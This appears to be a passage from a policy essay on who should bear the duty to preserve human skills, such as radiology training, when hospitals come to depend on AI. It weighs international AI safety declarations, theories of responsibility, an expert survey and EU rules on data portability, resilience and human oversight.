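Two months later, governments and companies tried to organise. On November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, they signed Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. The signatories treat this as a reason to cooperate, much as Held and Collins would.

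The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains different commitments for different parties:

- Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to have ways of shutting down models within their control.
- Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and recognise that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage.
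- Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents.

It is hard to say who signed because the official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

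*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't lose many customers by disclosing risks and being able to shut down a model, as they promised in Paris. Because Google is outside the declaration, they can still say that a rival will do whatever they refuse to do, but that is a poor excuse for breaking these promises. They would lose more customers if the declaration limited what they may build or sell, which it doesn't.

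In Collins's terms, the signatories have taken a step towards becoming a group that can act, but they aren't one yet. The declaration doesn't create a body that can make decisions for them or respond when one of them breaks a promise. On incident reporting, for example, they agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration also addresses different problems from the region's, mainly misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its stated aim is to lay the foundations for safe adoption, and nothing in it would keep a training programme open. Dependence could make the promise about shutting down models harder to keep. A developer that finds a dangerous fault can easily switch off a model that few people need, but if forty hospitals have no other way to read scans, switching off the model they use may harm more patients than leaving it on.

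### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to reach during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

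Nobody has signed the compact, so it doesn't yet commit anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two most important governments missing from Paris, so an agreement there could bring them in but will be harder to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

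Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, even though Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. There is a reasonable argument for regulating the development of the most advanced models in this order. If one country restricts development alone, companies may move the work elsewhere, leaving that country with much the same risks and less influence over them.

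But that argument doesn't apply to radiologists, because if a government pays its hospitals to keep training them, no rival country can undo the benefit by letting its own programmes close. A state is already organised, with a budget and the power to make rules, so it can protect its ability to do without AI while the negotiations continue.

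## Principles for dividing the duty

Suppose the region's hospitals finally meet, and everyone agrees that the training programme should reopen. They still have to decide who pays the annual cost of $12.5 million, and how much of the work the developers, the regulator and the doctors should each do.

On Young's model, everyone who takes part in the unjust process has a share of the duty, and nobody else does. *Why the social connection model fails* argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It may not be sufficient in the case of a patient whose scan goes to the AI because no doctor is free. That patient takes part in the region's dependence on AI, but it would be odd to give them a share of the duty.

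We could divide the duty according to what people caused, what they gained, what they can do, what their job is, or what they knew. Each of these principles sounds reasonable, but in some cases each leads to a result that is hard to accept.

### Who caused it, and who gained

Most people start with contribution, the principle that whoever causes a problem should fix it. This is fair to those who didn't cause it, and people are more careful when they expect to pay for the problems they cause. In the region, the first sixteen hospitals to stop hiring would each owe about $780,000 a year. But each saves only $500,000, so they would be worse off than if nobody had invented the scan reader, while the 24 hospitals that followed would keep everything they save. The seventeenth hospital may have bought the same system for the same reasons a week after the sixteenth, but it would owe nothing because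 it bought later.

Under the benefit principle, those who profit from an arrangement should bear the costs it imposes on others, even if they didn't cause those costs. All forty hospitals save the same amount, so each would owe $312,500 and keep $187,500 of its savings. The developers profit too, so the hospitals' shares should probably be smaller. This division looks much fairer, and the savings would cover the cost.

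Patients gain from the AI too, not only hospitals and developers. Someone whose cancer the AI found, when a tired doctor would have missed it, has gained more than any hospital, yet hardly anyone thinks this patient should pay extra to train radiologists. We could exempt the patient by counting only gains that came from other people's losses, since finding the cancer harmed nobody. But we would then have to know what caused those losses, which brings back the questions about contribution.

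### Who can fix it, and who could see it coming

The capacity principle gives the task to whoever can do it best or most cheaply. The main argument for it is that patients need radiologists and have little reason to care who provides them. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a related argument that the costs of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. If a ministry can reopen the programme with one line in its budget, while forty hospitals would need a year of meetings, the ministry should do it.

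Capacity is a good guide to who should act but a much worse guide to who should bear the cost, because people's capacities often reflect their earlier choices. Suppose one hospital kept its senior radiologists at its own expense and another dismissed them. Only the first can teach trainees, so under the capacity principle it must do the work and the other is excused. Hospitals that expect this have a reason to give up their ability to teach. The obvious solution is for the first hospital to teach and the second to pay.

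The argument for dividing the duty by knowledge is that people can't avert a danger they can't see, so those who see it early have a duty that others lack. In the region, that duty would fall on the programme's director and perhaps the developers.

Taken literally, this principle gives people a reason not to investigate. A developer that tests whether doctors lose their skills acquires a duty that a rival can avoid by running no tests. In *Responsibility and ignorance*, a reply to Young, Hayward argues that privileged people's ignorance about racial injustice can be motivated, so changing how they understand their responsibilities isn't enough, and disruptive politics may be needed to interrupt the ignorance. Hospital managers may likewise prefer not to know how many trainees are left. The principle should therefore also cover what each party could easily have found out, as a hospital could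 by calling the director.

The revised version also protects people who warn others. A director who has warned all forty hospitals has already met most of the duty that comes from knowledge alone, and shouldn't bear the largest share of the overall duty for having paid attention.

### Whose job it is

Dividing work by role avoids a lot of argument. A building's fire officer checks the exits without first working out who caused the risk of fire or who benefits from the building. Everyone else can do their own work and knows whom to ask if an exit is blocked. But this works only for tasks already assigned to someone, and no one was assigned to count the hospitals that were still hiring.

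*What is My Role in Changing the System?* (Zheng, 2018) proposes a more ambitious version, the *Role-Ideal Model*. It holds that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen, because roles are where social structures meet individual action. A role leaves room for interpretation, and Zheng wants people to push its boundaries. A hospital's purchasing manager normally compares prices and checks that a product is safe. A manager with a higher ideal of the job would also ask how the product would affect trainees. If enough managers did this, the question would become an ordinary part of purchasing.

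This tells people where to begin, which Young's model often doesn't, but it may not tell them what to aim for. Another manager might sincerely believe that the ideal purchasing manager gets patients the best scan reader at the lowest price, and would push the boundaries of the role in the opposite direction. A manager who raises the question can also lose the argument, because the board still wants its $0.5 million.

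Fraser (2020), in *Opting-In*, accepts Zheng's model but argues that others can make stronger claims only on people who chose their role. Patients therefore bear less responsibility, and rightly so. The spread of AI makes the distinction between chosen and unchosen roles harder to apply. A radiologist who chose medicine thirty years ago opted into reading scans and perhaps into teaching, but not into supervising software. Marin avoids this problem by attaching responsibility to people's positions in a structure instead of their roles. The remaining radiologists, for example, have bargaining power because they are scarce, which is a feature of their position and not of their role.

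Supervising software is becoming a role of its own. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) examines what the job involves when the system is an agent that takes many small steps. In the paper's example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every step would take up the time she hoped to save, but if she reviewed only general patterns, she could miss what matters to her, such as a student's confidence.

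Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent do most of her overseeing before and after it acts. She sets rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over to her, then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. They regard this as an obligation of her role. If the agent still does harm, she has to answer for it even if she was not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. They call this *strict moral answerability*. They also separate failures in specifying the instructions, translating them for the system, complying with them and inspecting the results, because where to look for responsibility depends on which kind of failure occurred.

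For an AI that reads scans, this would mean deciding in advance which doubtful scans go to a doctor, and checking a sample of the rest. The account is attractive because somebody is responsible for every system. But each overseer is responsible only for their own system, so all forty hospitals could oversee theirs perfectly and the training programme could still close.

The role may still carry a wider duty, because only people who can read scans can set the rules and inspect the results. If every hospital needs two radiologists for this, the region needs 80, the number it had left in the earlier example, where five retired each year. So if the hospitals take oversight seriously, they need at least five new radiologists a year between them, a quarter of the reopened programme's class of 20. Oversight therefore requires somebody to keep training doctors, even if the region doesn't keep its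 whole profession.

### Using several ties at once

The political philosopher David Miller's *connection theory* assigns responsibility to the party with the strongest ties to those who suffer, rather than choosing among such principles. Miller argues that we have to hold somebody responsible because it is "morally intolerable", as the philosopher Thom Brooks quotes him, to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it.

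Miller counts six ties, which Collins (2016) defines in *Distributing states' duties*. Someone may have caused the situation, be to blame for it, benefit from it, be especially able to remedy it, or belong to a community with the victims. The sixth tie is *outcome responsibility*, which means that the situation counts as the result of someone's own agency even if they did nothing blameworthy. A hospital that in good faith stopped hiring probably has this tie to the closure. None of the six always takes priority, so when they apply to different parties, we have to compare how strong they are.

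The table does something similar with the five principles, based on the situation after the closure. The ratings are rough judgments, made on the assumption that nobody has concealed anything.

| | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity | Role | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong | Strong | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Regulator or ministry | Some | Weak | Strong | Strong | Some |
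| First 16 hospitals | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Last 24 hospitals | Weak | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Radiologists | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Patients | Weak | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Suppliers of computing | Some | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |

In every column, either the developers or the public authorities have a strong rating. The developers are rated strong because they sold the systems, earned money from them and could see the orders, and the authorities because they can make rules for everyone and exist to protect the public. The regulator's current task covers only the product, so its strong rating for role depends on a broad view of what a regulator is for.

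The first sixteen hospitals to adopt AI caused the programme to close, though most of them couldn't have foreseen it. The last 24 bought their systems when anyone could see that the programme had already closed. People disagree about the suppliers of computing, whose chips and data centres make the arrangement possible but who may never have heard of the region. They could cut off its AI, but this would leave patients with neither software nor doctors.

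A radiologist's rating for role depends on which role we mean. As an employee, a radiologist can say that managers decide about trainees. But radiologists are also doctors, and doctors have long regarded teaching their successors as part of their professional role. The Hippocratic oath already included a promise to teach.

Critics commonly object that Miller's theory leaves the weighing to intuition, and the ranking in the table changes with the weights. If strong counts as 2, some as 1 and weak as 0, the developers score 7, the authorities 6, and the radiologists and both groups of hospitals 5 each. If role counts double, the authorities overtake the developers. Counting only role and knowledge can put the radiologists first, which would benefit the hospitals' managers.

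The complaint is fair, but a fixed formula would require the same judgments in choosing its weights, where they would be harder to see. Some comparisons also don't depend on the weights. The developers rate at least as high as the suppliers of computing and the patients in every column, so no choice of weights can make either group more responsible than the developers. The theory is therefore better at ruling out answers than at determining anyone's exact share.

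Brooks raises a different objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, which is that under Miller's theory, states that caused suffering and are to blame for it may avoid having to remedy it. In the region, a developer that concealed evidence about lost skills might avoid this duty if the ministry had closer ties to the patients and more power to help them. That would be unjust if the developer never had to pay, but the ministry can reopen the programme now and recover the cost from the developer afterwards.

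Collins argues that when a state has a duty, its members should bear the costs according to where the duty came from, and if that leaves a shortfall, other ties can be used to assign the rest. Applying this to the hospitals gives a sensible compromise. The first sixteen pay because they caused the closure, but each pays only up to the $500,000 it saves, which raises $8 million. The other 24 pay the remaining $4.5 million, or $187,500 each, because they benefit too. The early adopters end up no worse off than before they bought AI, and the late adopters keep most of their savings.

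### When the powerful party offers to help

Giving a powerful party a large share of the duty can make it more powerful. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) argues that models based on outcomes, capacity and social connection all fall short where domination is structural, meaning it comes from the positions people occupy. Overlooking this may reproduce domination in the name of justice. In an earlier paper, Gädeke (2019) distinguishes domination from opportunistic power, such as a robber's power over someone who happens to walk past.

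Suppose again that one developer has left the region's market. We may find no harmful outcomes, because the remaining developer has so far charged a fair price. It also has the capacity to help, since it is rich and could easily pay $12.5 million a year to reopen the programme. But the hospitals would then depend on it for their doctors as well as their software, and it could threaten to stop paying whenever they complained about either. Under Young's model, the developer would be expected to use its power well but would still keep that power.

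Gädeke proposes that dominators, dominated and peripheral agents share a *political* responsibility, because they all help sustain the domination by occupying their positions. They should acknowledge those positions and undermine them instead of simply using them. The developer might pay into a fund that it can't withdraw from or control, and the hospitals might negotiate jointly with the developer. Bystanders who play no part in the domination have a limited responsibility to support the struggle against it. The medical school in the neighbouring region, which had no responsibility on Young's model, would therefore have some.

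This warning is useful, but following it could be expensive. If an independent fund takes two years to set up and the developer would pay now, patients lose $80 million while they wait. A region might reasonably take the developer's money for those two years if it has a firm date to stop relying on it. Gädeke's argument also covers only domination, and patients would need radiologists even if no one were dominated.

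### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

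In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. They gave "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) the same ratings for most risks. People affected by AI without necessarily using it got 2 to 3, users got at most a moderate rating, and suppliers of computing and data got comparatively low ratings. Saeri and colleagues also write that deployers, suppliers and users bear "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings they report for suppliers and users. The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible.

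Two of the 24 risks, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, come close to unchosen lock-in. The first was an area of expertise for 111 experts, and the second for 127. Overreliance ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed something people care about. That seems likely, since the scale measured deaths, financial losses and violations of rights, and had no category for lost skills. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have adopted it.

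Developers and governments are generally held most responsible, but the experts' written comments on these two risks differ. One expert raised the rating for developers because they design the systems that preserve or erode people's autonomy. Another thought deployers would be responsible, because they can ignore even effective safeguards and have reasons to do so. A third held the user primarily responsible for loss of agency. On the related risk of unemployment, an expert compared chatbot makers to makers of solar cells, who don't have to look after coal miners. On that view, the forty hospitals, not the developers, should be responsible for the trainees.

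The ratings can't show which principle each expert used, because the study's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence. These correspond roughly to the principles of role, capacity and contribution. The definition doesn't include benefit or knowledge. Three experts could each give a cloud company a 3 for different reasons, one because it ought to act, one because it could, and one because the harm passes through its data centres. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and who would make the decisive difference.

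They also explain causal influence in two ways. In one passage, it belongs to the actor whose failure to act lets the harm happen, and in another, to the actor that causes or contributes to the harm. In the region, a ministry that ignored a warning fits the first description, and the hospitals fit the second.

This problem affects the high ratings for developers and governments less, because several principles support them. The low rating for suppliers is harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreement about suppliers is largely about values, such as how much distant causes should count, so more data wouldn't settle it.

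A dissenting comment about fraud also raises a doubt about the governments' rating. The commenter called regulators "minimally responsible", because a judge isn't responsible for crimes and a regulator's job is to hold others responsible. That may be right about fraud, where there is a fraudster to hold responsible. But when a training programme closes through no one's fault, the regulator may have no one to pursue, and the remaining task is to keep the programme open.

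### When somebody doesn't do their share

Suppose all forty hospitals agree to split the $12.5 million equally, at $312,500 each, and then ten refuse to pay. The other thirty can still keep the programme open for about $417,000 each. If fifteen refuse, the remaining 25 have to pay $500,000 each, which is all that each hospital saves by using AI. If more than fifteen refuse, those who pay are worse off than before they bought the AI.

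The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when people share a duty to help others, nobody has to do more because others do less. On this view, the thirty hospitals could pay their original $312,500 each and stop. That would raise about $9.4 million, enough for 18 hospitals to hire trainees. The hospitals would have treated one another fairly, but the programme would stay shut and patients would get no help.

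Philosophers who disagree often imagine two people walking past a pond where two children are drowning. Each should rescue one child, but one walker leaves. Few people would let the other go home after one rescue if the second was just as easy. The walker who left has treated the other unfairly, but that is between the two of them, and the second child shouldn't suffer for it. The hospitals' case is similar as long as the extra cost is modest. At $417,000 each, the thirty hospitals would still gain more than they spend and would spare patients a loss of $40 million, so they should probably pay.

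A defaulter still owes its share after others cover it. Many legal systems let an injured person recover a whole loss from one of several wrongdoers, who can then claim the others' shares from them. The thirty hospitals should have a similar claim against the ten. Without it, a hospital that expects the others to cover for it gains $312,500 by refusing. If a hospital can't pay because it is about to close a ward, the others may have to cover its share without expecting the money back.

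When one party fails to do its share of the duty, others can't always do it instead. Hospitals can pay for trainees, but they can't make a rule that binds a hospital outside their agreement. If the regulator fails to act, the hospitals' duty is to press it to act. Patients can do even less in the regulator's place, and one expert in the Delphi study warned that giving responsibility to people without leverage "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

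Saeri and colleagues point to the more serious possibility that developers and governments fail together. Competition tempts developers to press for weaker rules or offer to regulate themselves. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, concludes that voluntary action by developers isn't enough. If a developer offered to count the region's trainees in the regulator's place, the region would finally have its count, but it would come from a company that sells more software when hospitals believe they can do without trainees.

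## What developers, deployers, regulators and users each owe

Developers and public authorities should probably carry most of the duty, but some tasks can be done by only one party. For example, a ministry can't move a hospital's records out of a developer's software, and a developer can't make a hospital's doctors practise. To see which of these tasks the law already requires, suppose the forty hospitals are in the European Union.

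### Developers: making it possible to leave

A developer decides how its software stores customers' data, when to retire a model and which tests to run. Because nobody else controls these things, the developer owes its customers a way to move their data and settings elsewhere, notice before it retires a model, interfaces that also work with competitors' products, and an honest account of how they may become dependent on its product.

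The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers much of the first duty for services that customers use over a network. A customer can leave with at most two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible, and must hand over the customer's data in a format that other software can read. It may charge no more than the move costs it, and nothing from January 12, 2027. But the provider can hold back its own trade secrets, and it is unclear how much of a model a hospital could take if the developer had adjusted it to the hospital's scans. The rules don't cover software that a hospital runs on its own computers.

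Instructions can be harder to move to a new AI system than data. A hospital may tell its system in ordinary language which doubtful scans to send to a doctor, then add exceptions for years. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, use the term *rule debt* for the burden that builds up when an organisation's rules move into prompts and instructions for AI agents. A hospital that can export ten years of scans but not these instructions has to work out its own rules again.

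Developers have sometimes withdrawn products on their own authority. Hydari and Muzaffar recall that OpenAI did this with the ChatGPT plugins it had promoted in 2023. EU law is stricter about medical devices, which include software that reads scans. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a device if the interruption could seriously harm patients. A hospital can change vendors in that time, but training a radiologist takes far longer.

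Customers can also prepare for replacement themselves. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design in six layers. Commercial models sit in one layer, where they analyse data and can be swapped. The state controls the layers around them, which do the following:

- record where data came from
- choose which model gets each task
- apply the state's own restrictions
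- require human approval before anyone acts on a result
- keep logs, so that staff can go back to an earlier version

Wei and Shu propose testing a system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, so it would have struggled to pass this test.

The design is a proposal that nobody has tested. A small hospital could hardly build those layers alone, though forty hospitals could share one set. The design also calls for a reduced mode of working when no model is available, which helps a hospital only if it still has staff to do that work.

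Hydari and Muzaffar doubt that open interfaces do much to limit a supplier's power. Suppose the region's doctors reach their scan reader through a general AI agent. The company that owns the agent can build its own scan reader, steer requests towards the one it prefers, or learn from which answers doctors accept. A competitor's product can still connect, but it receives fewer and fewer requests. If Hydari and Muzaffar are right, there should be a duty to let the hospital choose which tool the agent uses, as well as a duty to provide interfaces.

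The duty to disclose has the least legal backing. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it won't require a developer to find out whether doctors read scans worse after using its product for a year. A developer that runs such a test may only give its rival an advantage, so the sensible rule would require both to run the same test and publish the results.

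None of the four duties requires developers to pay for trainees. They would have a good objection if one did, since they sell a tool and staffing is the hospital's business. Developers can also object that keeping an old model running takes computing power that newer models could use. The notice they owe should therefore depend on how long customers need. A few weeks is enough for a writing assistant, while a hospital may need six months and could reasonably pay for more.

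### Deployers: a fallback that works

A hospital knows where it uses AI, and it employs the people who would have to take over if a system failed. It should keep a register of the AI systems it depends on, prepare and rehearse a fallback for the important ones, and make sure some of its staff keep the skills to work without them.

Banks in the EU already have to do much of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support a critical or important function, a bank must also have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails or the service gets worse. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to transfer the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, and test the plan.

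Britain has rules similar to the EU's. Its financial firms must identify their important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, notes that the Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules, partly because the technology changes within months. The general rules still cover AI, but Shelby suspects that many firms check whether an AI system is fair and accurate without planning for its loss.

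Airlines are a better model for keeping a skill. After finding an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, without asking anyone to remove the autopilot. Hospitals could have doctors read some scans before the AI does.

### Sorting dependencies

Shelby's method for deciding which dependencies need most attention has five steps:

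1. List every AI system on which each important service depends.
2. Rank each system by *criticality*, meaning how badly its failure would damage the service, and by *substitutability*, meaning how easily the service could go on without it.
3. Decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become, as well as how long it may be unavailable, before the firm treats it as having failed.
4. Give each important dependency a fallback, and exercise it.
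5. Add up everything that relies on the same supplier.

The second step is to grade each dependency by how easily the firm could replace it. A dependency is substitutable if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if the firm could fall back on people or simpler software, and irreducible if neither is possible. Combining these grades with high or low criticality gives four tiers.

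| Tier | Criticality | If the AI is lost | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can replace it | Inform the board, plan an exit, and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Another provider, people or simpler software take over | Rehearse the change regularly |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can replace it | Make sure that nothing important comes to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | The firm can easily replace it | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

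Reading scans is highly critical. The region needs 200 radiologists, or five per hospital, to read them without AI, and a hospital that still has its five belongs in Tier 2. Shelby gives the example of a company whose customer-service chatbot is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could take over, but warns that the company will be tempted to cut the centre's staff. Those cuts would move the chatbot towards Tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should move.

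The hospitals have done much the same. With 80 radiologists left in the region, each hospital has two, who could read about 40 of every 100 scans if the AI failed. That is enough for emergencies, but for the other scans the fallback is what Shelby calls "fictional", because the plan lists people who don't exist. If five radiologists retire each year and nobody replaces them, after eight years each hospital will have one, who can read 20 of every 100 scans. A hospital that never rehearses the fallback could leave its register entry unchanged for all eight years.

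Another of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its old rule-based software for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank deletes the old software, the new model moves into Tier 1. Keeping old software in working order is fairly cheap, but doctors need practice and eventually retire, so hospitals have to do more than banks to maintain an equally good fallback.

Yet a hospital without a single radiologist could still put its scan reader in Tier 2, because the method counts the region's other developer as a substitute, just as it counts people. That makes sense for a bank that wants its services to survive a supplier's collapse, but it hides the loss of radiologists, which matters most to the region. Hospitals should therefore classify scan reading twice. One developer's product belongs in Tier 2 as long as the other developer remains, and the use of AI itself belongs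 in Tier 1 once the doctors have gone.

### The AI Act's duties, and their postponement

No comparable rule requires the region's hospitals to keep doctors as a fallback. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many hospitals to plan for continuity, but it covers attacks and technical failures, not the loss of a profession. The AI Act's rules on human oversight come closest.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if it appears to put people at risk.

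A hospital that suspends its scan-reading AI needs someone to read the scans, but Article 26 does not address this and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Its requirement for competent overseers gives a hospital a reason to employ a radiologist, but the hospital can meet it by hiring one from a neighbouring hospital, which does not increase the number of radiologists in the region.

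Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed both. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had published one of these, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) was updated.

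Many systems may remain exempt from these duties even after 2028. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later sales of the same model. So if the forty hospitals buy a scan reader that is on sale by July 2028, they may never owe these duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, which would include those used by public hospitals if the hospitals count as public authorities. The exemption also gives developers a reason to leave an old design unchanged or to describe a change as minor.

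Medical AI could leave this part of the Act before it takes effect. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament were considering whether to move medical devices to the section of the Act for products covered by their own laws. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that medical AI would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* presented device makers' argument that they already have to prove safety under device law and that a second procedure would duplicate the work without adding a useful check.

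The governments in the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and they prevailed in May, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. But the dispute is now over a revision of device law. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Parliament's health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

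This could affect hospitals more than developers. Under the Digital Omnibus, the laws for products in that other section are expected to adopt equivalents of Articles 8 to 15. Those articles include the duty to design for oversight but not the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers, which is in Article 26. Unless the new device law adds such a duty, a hospital could have a scan reader with a stop button but no one qualified to decide when to press it.

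The Digital Omnibus weakened a duty that already applies to both developers and hospitals. They must now "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Knowing how an AI system works is useful for a doctor, but it's a different skill from reading a scan.

A hospital manager who accepts all these duties could still object that they put careful hospitals at a disadvantage, because those hospitals pay for trainees and rehearsals while hospitals that don't keep the money. This is a strong reason to have a rule that makes the expensive duties compulsory for every hospital. Even without such a rule, each hospital should keep a register, which is cheap, and tell the others what it has found.

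### Regulators: looking at the total

Regulators can see every hospital's plans side by side. Suppose each of the forty hospitals names the same agency, which has ten radiologists available for emergencies, as its fallback. Together, the forty plans would count those ten radiologists as 400. Every hospital could pass its own rehearsal if they rehearsed on different days, but if a faulty update hit the twenty hospitals that share a developer, all twenty would call the agency the same morning. Shelby accepts that a single firm can't discover this kind of problem and that somebody needs to look at the whole sector.

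Errors are also easier to detect when hospitals pool their results. Suppose a hospital sees 100 cancers a year and its AI normally misses five of them, but an update doubles that to ten. If the hospital raises the alarm at nine misses, it has about a two in three chance of noticing the change within a year. The twenty hospitals that use the same developer's AI together see 100 cancers in less than three weeks, so a regulator that collected their results could find the fault much sooner.

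A regulator's first duty is to watch the combined effect of products it approves one at a time. In the region, this means knowing how many hospitals use a scan reader, how many still hire trainees, and which fallbacks they share. The AI Act requires public authorities to record their use of some high-risk systems in an EU database, but only for uses the Act lists, so scan readers would not be in it.

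Its second duty is to set common rules, so that careful hospitals don't lose out. For example, it could let each hospital either hire trainees or pay $312,500 a year into a fund. If 25 hospitals hire and 15 pay, the fund collects about $4.7 million, enough to give each hiring hospital $187,500 towards the $500,000 it spends on trainees. Every hospital then pays $312,500, and none saves money by leaving the training to others. Britain has had a related scheme since 2017, in which large employers pay a levy that they can spend on apprentices.

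The third duty is to maintain a public alternative. Marciniak argues that a company's decisions come to resemble government when its service is important and hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Marciniak also wants universities to keep enough computing and expertise of their own to test such companies' claims. A public teaching centre in the region could have doctors read a tenth of all scans before the AI checks them, which would occupy 20 radiologists if there are 4 million scans a year. Trainees would have somewhere to learn, and the public would get figures on the AI's accuracy that didn't come from its developer.

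Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed those demands. This could be a good reason to simplify approval of AI systems that read scans. But counting trainees and running a fund don't require any extra product tests, and a region with a working fallback can take the risk of approving new products faster.

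A harder objection is that governments are bad at predicting which skills will matter. A ministry in 1900 might have spent a fortune on training coachmen, and professions will always argue that the public needs more of them. A ministry should therefore pay only for skills that people would need to check the AI or replace it in a critical service, and review its list of these skills every year. It will still fund some skills for too long, but keeping a training programme for radiologists too long does far less harm than closing it too early.

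### Users: more together than alone

A patient can't keep a training programme open alone, so users' responsibility is mostly to take part in what their organisations do. Their participation matters because they notice things that managers and developers miss, and because officials seldom protect something unless people ask them to.

Professions have the most influence. A college of radiologists could require every trainee to read several thousand scans without AI before qualifying, which would bind all forty hospitals without a new law. Unions can protect the choice to work without AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Parents' groups can ask a school district to keep some lessons and exams free of AI, which a single family can't arrange. Voters can ask candidates whether they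 would fund the training programme.

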